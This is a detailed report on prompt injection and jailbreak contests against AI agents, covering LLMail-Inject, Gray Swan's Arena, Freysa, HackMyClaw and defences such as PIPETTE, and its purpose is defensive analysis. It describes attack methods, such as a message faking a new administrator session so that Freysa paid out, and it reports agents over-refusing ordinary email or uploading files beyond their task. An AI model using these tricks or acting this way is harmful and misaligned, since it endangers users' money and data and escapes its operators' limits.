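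LLMail-Inject's organisers dealt with some of these problems by reporting the share of teams that eventually solved each challenge, so a team that sends thousands of emails counts no more than one that sends ten. This measure still depends on which teams attempt a challenge and how long they persist. Useful results would include the share of attempts that worked, the share of attackers who succeeded, the number of scenarios that anyone broke and the number of attempts at each scenario.

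Some successes may also be luck. The Arena judged each attack only once, and when the organisers reran a sample of successful attacks on the models they had beaten, many failed. For the most robust models, at least half of the attacks worked again. These successes still matter because a single one is enough to lose money, but an attack that works half the time is less dangerous when others copy it than one that always works.

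None of these contests compared people who could read everyone's attempts with people who couldn't, so they can't show how much the charity's public page would help a crowd. LLMail-Inject, which hid the agent's replies, had a far lower success rate than the Arena. But it also used extra defences, different models and a different task, so hiding the replies may explain only a small part of the gap.

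Contests are very good at finding attacks that nobody had thought to test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the Arena's data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist known static attacks.

### The 2026 rounds

The first Arena tested models that developers have since replaced, so its ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds in 2026, the latest in August. Participants in these rounds had to try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unwanted payments, in tasks about as hard as those leading models now do.

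Attackers' discoveries in the Arena also feed into automated tests of newer models. Before Reflection AI released its open model Beam in November 2026, it had Gray Swan attack the model with Shade, a program trained partly on techniques from the Arena. Shade could make up to 200 attempts at each of 85 prompt injection scenarios. Reflection AI reports that individual attempts rarely succeeded, but that across prompt injection and several other kinds of misuse, a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. The 2025 contests showed the same pattern, although Shade had been trained against Claude models and might do better or worse on others.

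A static test of Beam and ten other open models gave more reassuring results. On the larger of its two sets of tasks, with one fixed attack text and no added defence, the attack succeeded in fewer than 1% of cases against five of the 11 models, and never against two. Reflection AI warns that the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt their text.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with a $300,000 challenge (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes the new version as more accessible to people of all backgrounds. If it attracts many beginners, the success rate per attempt could fall even if the models are no safer, so comparisons with earlier rounds will need to account for who took part.

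Reflection AI is also helping to sponsor a three-week contest against agents running in the software that companies use, rather than a simplified test version. The first Arena deliberately excluded filters, and LLMail-Inject tested filters on models that were small for their time. Contests against complete, current products could show whether layers of defence still work when hundreds of people attack them together.

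## What attackers and defenders gain from published attack collections

Every contest produces a collection of attacks, and its organisers have to decide who may read it. People also share attacks outside contests. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began posting jailbreaks on public forums, where others copied, tested and reworded them.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

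For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 across 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord chat servers and prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly from tags that users had added.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% posted only one. But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days. The most active one refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models soon after they came out.

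Shen and colleagues also grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine members. On average, two accounts shared one of these small families in two places over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared a larger family in seven places over 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and vary the jailbreaks that work and drop the rest. That is plausible, but part of the difference in duration arises because the gap between the first and last copy tends to grow with the number of copies. The day counts measure how long people kept sharing a jailbreak, not how long it kept working.

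A public collection lets defenders read the same attacks that attackers are reading, but it may lag behind the forums. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average, so a company that read the forums could have had about three weeks' warning. Some Discord users asked others not to post their jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. One family that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

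### How quickly old attacks stop working

Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest families by combining them with questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited the model from answering. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 37 of the 55 jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Without a jailbreak, that version answered 41% of the questions, because the list included milder topics such as legal advice. On the November 2023 version, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time.

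The improvement was limited. The most effective jailbreaks still worked 47.7% of the time on the November version. Changing 5% of the words raised the rate to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. OpenAI had apparently made the model recognise particular jailbreak texts more than the technique behind them.

Newer evidence on agents comes from running old attacks on other models. The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena selected 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model and reran them on 15 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because some of the attacks had been written for it. However, the organisers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios,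 so no more than 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, at least 36% of the others must have worked on it too. The success rate fell by more than half in one model generation, but about one in six of the old attacks still worked.

Abdelnabi and colleagues did the same with LLMail-Inject, replaying its attacks on models that had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, the rate was 32%. These rates are far above the 0.8% of first-phase submissions that met every goal, partly because the replay counted any attack that made the model use the email tool without permission, even if a detector would have caught it.

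The same models had looked much safer on older tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite earlier results in which attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time across several agent benchmarks, and attacks on Meta SecAlign less than 5% of the time. Most attacks in those benchmarks come from a few templates, while 839 people wrote the LLMail-Inject attacks, many of which read like ordinary office email. Published attacks seem to lose effectiveness fastest when they resemble the examples developers train against.

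None of these experiments followed the same attack on the same product month by month, so they don't reliably show how long a published attack keeps working. They do suggest that an operator who keeps an old model running shouldn't count on old attacks becoming less effective.

### Learning the strategy instead of copying the text

A copied attack was written for a particular target, so it may mention the wrong tool or task when used against another agent. A defender who has seen it can also block it. Someone who understands why the attack worked can write a new version for a different agent.

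Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model rewrite successful email attacks for new goals. On GPT-4o, 28% of the rewritten attacks made the agent upload a file and 45% made it delete a calendar entry. The original attacks, unchanged, worked 37% of the time on a data analysis agent that could also send email.

In a further experiment, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the successful attacks from the contest's second phase, ten at a time. After each batch, the model updated a list of techniques and a set of instructions for producing attacks. The finished list had 12 families, such as posing as someone in authority or applying social pressure. GPT-5.4 then used the instructions to write 500 new attacks, without feedback or a chance to revise. Ninety of them (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini, and ten (2%) worked on GPT-5.2.

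This is more worrying than the replay results, although the percentages are lower. A developer can train a model on every text in a public collection, but attackers will keep writing new ones. At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs about 50 texts on average to find one that works, and a language model can write 50 emails in minutes. An attacker who could also see the responses and revise the texts would probably do better. Abdelnabi and colleagues say their figures don't show how vulnerable the two models could be.

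The experiment can't show how much the contest data helped. GPT-5.4's training data probably covered prompt injection in some depth, so the model might have written some working attacks without the contest data. A fair comparison would have GPT-5.4 write another 500 attacks without access to that data.

In the Arena, an attack's broad type had been a poor predictor of its success, but GPT-5.4 had full examples to learn from. Once a stranger has read the full messages on the charity's page, blocking those exact words won't help much.

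### Blocking a whole family after one example

Defenders can generalise from examples too. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the view that some jailbreaks will always get through, so developers should learn to block each new kind quickly. Their approach has three steps:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that worked.

2. A language model summarises its strategy and writes many variants, each aimed at a different harmful request.

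3. The developer trains a filter on the variants, along with harmless requests so that it doesn't learn to block everything.

The researchers tested this with six known types of jailbreak on three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones. After seeing one example of each type, the best filter reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6%. For altered versions of each type, such as ones that disguised the request with a different code, the reduction was 93.6%.

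Much of the filter's effectiveness came from training on the generated variants. When the researchers trained it on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the familiar and altered versions. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each type, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. A filter that searched for telltale character patterns also did well against familiar attacks, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the altered ones.

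The best filter blocked hardly any additional harmless requests, but the test was easy. The harmless requests were real ChatGPT conversations from which other researchers had already removed inappropriate material, and the filter had trained on requests from the same collection. Shen and colleagues found that many jailbreaks closely resemble ordinary requests for role-play. A filter trained on such jailbreaks could start blocking harmless role-play requests, and Peng and colleagues' test might not reveal the problem.

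Nobody designed new attacks against the updated filters either. All the attacks were static, because the researchers had fixed the altered versions in advance. They acknowledge that people who know how the response works may be able to design attacks around it.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first success. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a jailbreak afterwards from the model's answer. But the charity might not discover a false payment until the real supplier complained weeks later, and by then other strangers could have used the same trick. Peng and colleagues say the approach suits failures that do little harm individually, so it could limit the loss of £50 vouchers but is a poor way to protect a £20,000 invoice.

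The organisers of LLMail-Inject later used a similar idea against injections, with their blocklist of paraphrases and their new instructions for the judge. They told the judge to flag an email "when in doubt", which probably catches more attacks but may also stop more honest messages. Microsoft also updated its text classifier between the phases. The new version detected 67.8% of the first-phase attacks that had made the agent use its tool, up from 60.4%, but the attackers had improved too, and it detected only 48.7% of such attacks from the second phase.

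### More successful attacks, worse training material

Training the agent itself on known attacks should protect it more deeply than a filter, and it seems natural to collect as many successful attacks as possible to train on. *PIPETTE* tested that assumption.

The researchers used two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that learn to write injections by trial and error. Each program attacked the same small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 training tasks. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on RL-Hammer's successful attacks and another on PISmith's, and tested both copies on 40 different tasks with three attacks that neither copy had seen. The table also includes PIPETTE's own attack generator. The table's last column gives the success rate of whichever unseen attack succeeded most often.

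| Source of training attacks | Training tasks broken | Attacks collected | Best unseen attack after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% |

PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but the agent trained on its attacks was much easier to fool. That agent was fooled on 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. This gap of 20 percentage points is suggestive but not conclusive. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of the four combinations, but outside the combination shown in the table, the results differed by only one or two tasks. The evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a safer agent is therefore stronger than the evidence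 that PISmith's attacks are worse for training.

He and colleagues consider repetition a likely cause, but don't claim to have shown that it is the only one. A program rewarded for every successful attack can keep using one trick that works, because finding a second earns it nothing extra. RL-Hammer's inventors had tried rewarding variety, but the program learned to earn that reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist one trick very well and remain vulnerable to others.

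### Rewarding new tricks

PIPETTE tries to measure variety in strategies instead of words. A language model describes how each successful attack misled the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. The program turns each description into a list of numbers, x, and looks for a small set of basic strategies, the columns of a table D, that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions. It chooses D and the weights γ for each description to make the total of

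½‖x − Dγ‖² + α × (sum of the absolute weights)

as small as possible. The first part penalises a poor match. The second penalises using many strategies at once, so each description ends up as a mixture of only a few.

When the generator produces a new attack, another language model rates from 0 to 1 how completely the known strategies explain it. A successful attack earns a bonus of 1 minus that rating. A variation on a familiar trick might be rated 0.9 and earn 0.1, while an unfamiliar trick rated 0.2 would earn 0.8. A failed attack earns no bonus, however original it is. The program regularly adds new strategies to the table and keeps the old ones, so returning to an earlier trick also earns little.

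The strategies that PIPETTE collected also explained more of an outside set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a language model's rating of how well they explained those attacks reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's rating levelled off near 0.20. This fits the explanation that variety led to the improvement, but nobody has checked the ratings against human judgements. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so variety may not account for the whole improvement.

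The other half of PIPETTE changes how the agent is trained. Training on attacks can make an agent overly cautious, so that it completes fewer ordinary tasks. One small Llama model's completion rate fell from 40% to 15%. PIPETTE teaches the agent to check whether outside text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gives feedback on individual words by comparing how likely the agent would be to write each one when told to ignore the injection and when told to obey it. With this training, the Llama model completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

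The next table shows how often an automated search with up to 248 attempts per task broke three agents.

| Agent | Before PIPETTE | With an earlier trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

These are excellent results, but they come from PIPETTE's inventors, and the test had only 40 tasks. The search used a small language model to write its attacks, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. It therefore simulated an attacker who refines attacks over repeated attempts but doesn't really know how the defence works, although He and colleagues say a defence should withstand people who do.

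The number of texts in a public collection can be a poor guide to how many tricks it could help an agent resist. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different texts, and 92,615 of them fit no group when a program sorted them by wording. But varied wording is weak evidence of varied techniques, since RL-Hammer learned to fake diversity that way. GPT-5.4 sorted the successful second-phase attacks in LLMail-Inject into only 12 families of techniques. The collection does have the advantage that hundreds of people with different ideas wrote it.

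### Publishing everything or almost nothing

Organisers differ widely in what they release. The table uses Abdelnabi and colleagues' comparison, with the Arena added. Gandalf is a game in which players try to make a model reveal a password, and b³ is a later collection of attacks on agents.

| Collection | Size | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 279,000 attacks | All |
| LLMail-Inject | 208,095 different texts | All |
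| b³ | 194,331 attacks | A subset that its creators rated as lower quality |
| Gray Swan's early 2025 contest | 1.8 million attempts | None |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 8,648 successes | 95 successful attacks |

LLMail-Inject's organisers released every submission, including the failures, with a code for each team, the time and the yes-or-no feedback, so readers can follow a team from its first failed email to the one that worked. The organisers also published the defences, except Microsoft's text classifier, for which they released only the verdicts. They told participants beforehand that the entries would become public.

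The contest organisers published the attack data mainly so that other people could use it to test defences and train models. They acknowledge that it could also help attackers but consider the risk limited, because the contest covered one narrow task in a simulated email program. Their own experiments weaken that argument, since the attacks also worked on a data-analysis agent and, after rewriting, on files and calendars. The organisers also point to the second phase, in which nobody beat GPT-4o mini with every defence switched on. But they already had the attacks, so they could have improved the defences without publishing anything.

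A better argument for full release is that it helps people outside large AI companies. A university group can check the published results, and a small firm that sells email agents to charities can test its product against thousands of realistic attacks. Neither could run a contest with hundreds of participants. They do need to keep each team's attacks entirely in either the training set or the test set, as Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, a defence may score well because it was trained on near-copies of the test attacks.

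The Arena's organisers published their testing software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked against Alibaba's open Qwen model and failed against every closed model. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones. The British and American government AI security institutes received the full set, and other researchers can ask the organisers to test a model on it. The organisers describe their most reusable attacks only in general terms "to prevent misuse", and presumably held back the rest for the same reason.

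The reruns give that concern some support. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5. Publishing the 44 could have put users of many products at risk at once, whereas the 95 put few users of closed models at risk.

These attacks do leave Qwen users exposed. Alibaba can release a better version, but it can't update the copies that people have already downloaded. A charity that runs one of those copies bears some of the risk of publication and gains little from it, because attacks chosen because they fail on other models are little help in learning how to protect agents in general.

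Under the Arena's private sharing policy, Anthropic receives the attacks on Opus 4.5 but OpenAI and Google don't, even though many of those attacks also work on their models. The government institutes have the full set and could warn the other companies. Wider sharing among developers would give defenders much of the benefit of publication without giving every attacker the texts. It would still leave out small firms unless someone vetted them and gave them access.

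Organisers could also publish the full texts after a delay. The Gemini results suggest that waiting for a new generation of models would make many attacks less useful but not harmless, especially to people still using the old models. The charity faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It could publish the number of attempts and a general description of each, and send the full messages privately to the company that supplies its agent, which has the most use for them.

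## Live agents and products under public attack

In November 2024, a group of developers gave an AI agent called Freysa real money to guard. Strangers could read its instructions, its code and every earlier message, much as they can on the charity's page. Freysa lost the money in about a week.

### How Freysa lost $47,000

Freysa, an AI agent, held a pool of cryptocurrency that started at $3,000 and had instructions never to give the money to anyone. People paid to send it messages of up to 1,000 characters, and a language model decided after each one whether to approve a payment. If it approved, software sent the whole pool to the sender without asking a person. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, is sceptical of such challenges when the instructions are hidden, but here anyone could inspect them. But the developers didn't say exactly which language model the agent used, according to SourcePulse's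 *agent by 0xfreysa*.

The Freysa agent received 482 messages from 195 people. Some senders posed as security auditors, and others made emotional or philosophical appeals. The last message claimed to open a new administrator's session and told the agent that its tool for approving payments was for incoming money. The sender then offered a $100 donation. The agent used the tool to accept it, which paid the sender $47,316.05, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024).

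In the failed message that The Block quotes, the sender tried to talk the agent out of its rule. The winner instead convinced the agent that its tool did something else. The charity's rule about phoning suppliers could fail in the same way if a stranger persuaded the agent that new bank details only corrected a typing error and that the rule therefore didn't apply.

### Whether the winner learned from the record

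The winner could have read 481 failed messages and the agent's replies to them. The winning message took a different approach from the failed appeals, as one would expect from someone who had read them. But it also depended on knowing what the payment tool did, which its author could probably have worked out from the published code. And it imitated the start of a new session, a common trick that many attackers in LLMail-Inject also used. It is impossible to tell from the message alone whether its author relied on the earlier attempts, the code or a familiar trick.

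The agent also had access to some of the record. Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the project's documentation, says that the model received at least ten earlier user messages and had room for more than 50,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. That is enough for roughly 200,000 characters of English, or about 100 exchanges if each message and each reply took up 1,000 characters. Having old messages in view is a much weaker kind of learning than being retrained on them, though SourcePulse describes the agent as learning from all past interactions.

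So Freysa could see recent failed attacks and still approved the payment, whereas most of the defenders in Jain and colleagues' experiments started afresh each time. The winning message's claim that a new session had begun may have helped by suggesting that the earlier messages no longer mattered, though nobody seems to have tested the message without it.

### What the rising price did

The first message cost $10, and each one after that cost 0.78% more than the last, up to a limit of $4,500, so the price doubled about every 89 messages. By the end, a message cost $444.36 according to Willison, or $449.22 according to a later article, The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting* says that fees eventually reached $4,500, but that was only the limit. It also gives an average of $418.93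 per message, which can't be right, because the developers put 70% of the fees into the pool and an average that high would have produced a prize of more than $140,000. The published fee rule gives an average of about $110.

A price per attempt discourages people from resending the same message until it works. Whether an attempt is worth paying for depends on the price, the prize and the chance of winning:

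chance needed to break even = price of a message / size of the pool

The first sender paid $10 to try for a prize of about $3,000, and needed a 0.3% chance of success to break even. By the last message, the fee was about $444 and the prize was $47,316, so the break-even chance had risen to 0.9%. After 481 failures, a typical message probably had less than a 0.9% chance of success, but a sender with a good new idea could reasonably expect better odds than a typical sender.

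Charging for messages didn't protect the prize, largely because most of each fee went into it. The fee rule implies that the players together spent about $53,000, more than the winner took. But that didn't help defend the agent, because the winner only had to cover the cost of their own messages. An email agent can't easily charge for messages anyway, because honest suppliers would have to pay too.

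### Later rounds

The developers changed the rules in later games, and people kept winning. The Block reports that the second game capped the price of a message at $20, because the cost of the first had put many people off. Someone won $12,920.08 from it using a method similar to the first winner's.

The lower limit may have allowed a new kind of attack. According to *Freysa AI Explained*, a blog post by the payment company Plisio, the developers had strengthened the safeguards, and the winner filled the conversation with role-play until the agent treated it as a change to its instructions. If that account is right, the attacker exploited the history that the agent could see. Sending 50 messages to set this up would have cost at most $1,000 in the second game, compared with more than $22,000 at the first game's final price.

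In the third game, the developers hid the instructions at first and revealed them over seven days. Players had to get the agent to say "I love you" within a conversation of five messages, at up to $200 per message, and the winner took $20,843.04. The win is only weak evidence that hiding the instructions doesn't help, because the goal was also quite different, and an agent may say three words more readily than it hands over money.

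Alea Research, which studies cryptocurrency projects, also describes a "guardian" model that screened messages for manipulation and checked the agent's consistency. In a later game about memes, the winner got past these defenses by triggering a test feature in the software. The developers needed to find and remove that feature before opening the game to the public, since training against persuasion would not have prevented the attack.

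### An email agent that kept its secret

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval, a software developer, invited the public to attack an agent called Fiu, which he had given an email address. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, software for building personal assistants, and used Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. It had access to a file of secrets. About 15 lines of instructions prohibited it from revealing the secrets, changing its own files or running commands from emails, and it had no separate filter. The challenge's website, hackmyclaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), offered a prize, which donors had raised to $1,000 by 26 February.

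Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders and no leaks three days after he posted his AI agent's email address on the forum. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people, also with no leaks. The later totals are higher because the challenge continued after the first count, though two-thirds of the emails and about four-fifths of the senders had arrived in the first three days. The number of people may be slightly lower than the number of senders, as one person can use several addresses.

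Attackers learned very little from each other. The rules allowed people to share techniques only after the contest ended. According to one answer on the website, the public log showed the sender and time of each email but not the contents, but according to another, the organiser added subject lines. Several subject lines that Irarrázaval quotes describe an emergency or a compliance audit, so a reader of the log might have learned which pretexts others had tried.

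They also learned little from Fiu. It had instructions not to reply without its owner's approval, though it was technically able to. Answering everyone would have cost too much, so an attacker whose email failed usually heard nothing and couldn't tell whether the agent had nearly complied, refused at once or barely read the message. Irarrázaval thinks this made a large difference. Most of the attacks he saw were single attempts, and he considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

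### The agent worked out that people were testing it

The challenge's website said Fiu had "no idea he's the target", but by around the 500th email the agent had written in its memory that the volume of attacks suggested "a coordinated security exercise". Some people had also written to congratulate Fiu on the challenge's popularity. When one of them sent a screenshot, Fiu replied that the congratulations could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets.

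Fiu probably got another clue from reading its emails in batches. It checked every hour at first, then every three hours to save money. If 4,000 emails arrived evenly over three days, each hourly check would bring in about 56 and each three-hourly check about 167. A cleverly disguised request for the secrets is easier to recognise among dozens of clumsy ones. Irarrázaval acknowledged in an online discussion that reading emails together affected the test, and said that using a new assistant for each email would have cost more.

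A real attacker would rarely face an agent this suspicious. If someone sends the charity one false invoice on an ordinary day, the genuine invoices around it make it harder to notice. A test that surrounds every attack with hundreds of others measures how the agent behaves when it is obviously under attack.

After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. The result doesn't reflect this problem, and nobody measured how many legitimate emails Fiu mishandled. Fiu had little ordinary work to get wrong, and Freysa had even less because its instructions never allowed it to pay anyone, so neither challenge penalised an agent for refusing everything.

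The attacks caused trouble even though all of them failed. Google suspended Fiu's email account because of the heavy traffic and took three days to restore it. The first 4,000 emails cost Irarrázaval about $200 in model fees, or five cents each, and by 6,000 he had spent about $500. The defender paid for every attempt and the attackers paid nothing, whereas in Freysa's game the attackers paid for each one. An attacker who only wanted to stop the charity from answering its email could do so without fooling the agent.

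### Why the two results are hard to compare

The two challenges differed in almost every way that might matter.

| | Freysa (first game) | HackMyClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Undisclosed, from 2024 or earlier | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Attacker's goal | Make the agent approve a payment | Make the agent send out a secret |
| Agent's instructions | Public | Outlined on the website, main rules published after three days |
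| What attackers saw of earlier attempts | Full messages and replies | Senders, times and apparently subject lines |
| Feedback on an attempt | A reply | Usually none |
| Cost of an attempt | $10 to about $444 | Nothing |
| What the agent saw of earlier attempts | At least ten messages | Its own notes and probably other emails in the batch |
| Prize | $47,316 | $1,000 |
| Attempts | 482 | About 6,000 |
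| Result | Lost on the last attempt | No leak |

The difference between Freysa's public record and Fiu's private one may explain why only Freysa was defeated, but so may Fiu's much newer model, its lack of replies, or its suspicion of everything it received. Willison emphasizes the model. He thinks AI companies have made these attacks much harder by training their best models against injections. The contest results for newer models fit that view, but HackMyClaw adds little support because Irarrázaval didn't try the same emails on an older model.

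Free attempts should have helped Fiu's attackers, who made more than twelve times as many as Freysa's. But Freysa's far larger prize should have helped its attackers, since someone with a valuable new technique has more reason to use it for $47,000 than for $1,000. The task also mattered, because Freysa's attackers needed the agent to make one wrong decision, while Fiu's had to get it to reveal the secret and also send an email it had been told not to send.

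Luck could explain part of the difference as well, because there was only one success in total. Suppose that all 6,482 messages were equally likely to work and that just one did. The chance that it would be one of the 482 sent to Freysa is

482 / 6,482 ≈ 7%

That is unlikely but far from impossible. The real chances weren't equal, but the calculation shows that a single success can establish little.

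If the 6,000 failed emails to Fiu were independent attempts with the same chance of success, that chance was probably below one in 2,000. However, one person sent 20 variations in four minutes, the agent skipped an unknown number of emails, and almost nobody got enough feedback to improve. The estimate therefore applies to strangers who mostly write once and get no reply. Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and he wouldn't use such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

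Researchers could separate some of the causes fairly easily. Freysa's messages are public, so a researcher could send all 482 to an agent with the same instructions and a current model to see how much the model matters when the attacks stay the same. Irarrázaval says that with unlimited funds he would reply to every email, and that he would also like to try weaker models. Changing one of these at a time would be more informative than changing both. To measure how much the record of past attempts helps attackers, the organiser would need to run two copies of the agent and show the log to only one group of attackers, as Jain and colleagues did with automated attackers.

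### Losses outside organised challenges

Some agents have lost money in attacks outside any contest. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet, and Bankrbot, a bot that could move money out of such a wallet. In its account, the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital token that gave the wallet wider permissions. The attacker then got Grok to decode a disguised instruction and pass it on, and Bankrbot sent the attacker about $150,000.

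Grok decoded some text, and Bankrbot acted on a request from an account with the right permissions. Neither action was a very strange mistake by itself, so a test of either bot alone could have missed the problem. The charity would face a similar risk if it let a second agent make payments whenever the email agent requested them, because a stranger who fooled the email agent could trigger payments without having to fool the second agent.

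HackMyClaw's unclaimed $1,000 prize is weak evidence about what an agent could withstand when it controls $150,000. Thieves and contest entrants won't be the same people, since only thieves risk prison, but someone who could reliably get an agent to move money might earn 150 times as much from a theft like this as from reporting a leak to Irarrázaval.

Agents can also lose money or expose files when nobody is trying to trick them. In another incident from the same paper, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency. Apparently by mistake, the agent sent its entire holding of one token, which its operator estimated was worth about $450,000. An OpenAI agent in training uploaded a workbook to a public file-sharing site because its collaborators couldn't open the local copy, although the task called for local files.

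Attack success rates leave out losses like these, but the losses matter to a defender because the remedy for attacks may also prevent them. A limit of $500 per payment would have stopped most of Lobstar Wilde's loss, whether the stranger was a thief, a joker or someone honestly asking for money.

### Why reports about products seem to disagree

Challenges like Freysa end when someone wins, but a company has to keep its product running after an attack succeeds and decide what to tell the public. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says the result can be confusing from outside, because models look very easy to break on social media, while some companies' papers make it look very hard.

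The disagreement arises partly because posts about successful attacks leave out the failed attempts that came before, while companies count every attempt when they calculate a success rate.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attack attempts at each. The success rate was 0.56% per attempt, which implies about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. All of them came from 13 scenarios, which therefore averaged between three and four successes each, or about 1.7% of attempts. At that rate, 40 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success.

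If the charity's agent had a job like one of those 13, the forty strangers would be about as likely to succeed as not, but if it had a job like one of the other 27, they would probably all fail. The charity couldn't easily tell which kind of job its agent had without testing it.

This estimate could overstate or understate the risk. Anthropic's tests used an automated attacker that could make all 200 attempts itself, so forty strangers working separately might succeed less often. The figures are also for the model without Anthropic's extra safeguards, which a customer may have switched on. But some of the 13 scenarios must have been weaker than the group's average, and real attackers don't have to stop at 200 attempts.

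A system card is also more useful to an operator if it describes what attackers saw after each failed attempt. Attackers could make many attempts against both Fiu and Freysa, but only Freysa's attackers could read the replies.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

In 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models meant to stop jailbreaks by checking what people ask Claude and what it answers. A filter that stops jailbreaks won't necessarily stop prompt injections, but both kinds of filter face attackers who try repeatedly.

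Davies's team also attacked the classifiers, and did similar work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The team found several attacks, reported them and worked with the companies to fix them. Reporting attacks this way gives the developer the details before other attackers can copy them. The public learns less, and has to trust that the fix addressed the weakness and not just the reported examples.

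In Freysa's second game, a player soon won with the same general approach as the first winner, even though the developers had seen exactly how that approach worked and, by Plisio's account, had improved the safeguards. Checking that the old message no longer works is therefore not enough. A developer should also ask people, preferably including whoever found the original flaw, to attack the repaired version, and should allow them enough attempts to try variations.

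Fixing flaws quickly matters because every agent with the same weakness stays exposed until the fix reaches it. Some developers have repaired a jailbreak after a researcher reported it, while others have released new models with the same weakness. A company could make its record easier to judge by publishing three dates for each serious flaw: when someone reported it, when the fix reached customers, and when testers last failed to get around the fix. The number of flaws it has paid bounties for is much less informative, since a large number could reflect either a weak product or a thorough search.

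A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, which gives attackers a legal way to profit from what they find. Reflection AI is helping to sponsor a three-week public contest that will do this for agents in the software that companies actually use. The meaning of the results will depend on whether participants see only what a normal customer sees or also get the agents' design and each other's attempts.

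Fixes are harder to deliver for an open model like Reflection AI's Beam, because the company can't update copies that people have already downloaded. A bounty on such a model still helps businesses that build products on it, because they can add checks around the model without waiting for a new version.

### Counting what an agent tries to do

Reflection AI is running a live test of Beam that avoids some of the problems with Freysa and HackMyClaw. It and Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave when working on their own, have put Beam in charge of a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection AI's New York office. Beam sets prices, finds suppliers and arranges deliveries, so unlike Freysa or Fiu it has useful work to do, and it would lose customers if it refused every request.

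The agent also can't lose more than the organisers allow. Andon Labs sets spending limits outside the model, and a person has to approve bank transfers. These controls could make the agent look safer than it is, because a bad payment that never reaches the bank causes no loss. Reflection AI therefore counts the actions the agent attempts as well as the outcome. If the charity did the same, it would learn that its agent had tried to pay a false invoice even when the phone call to the supplier stopped the payment.

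Employees can already use a shared chat channel to pressure the agent to order items or change prices. In a later phase, it will trade with several participants, some possibly hostile, and will be able to make loans and issue its own currency. Beam was not built specifically to resist a crowd of strangers, and an office of colleagues is a gentler test than the public internet.

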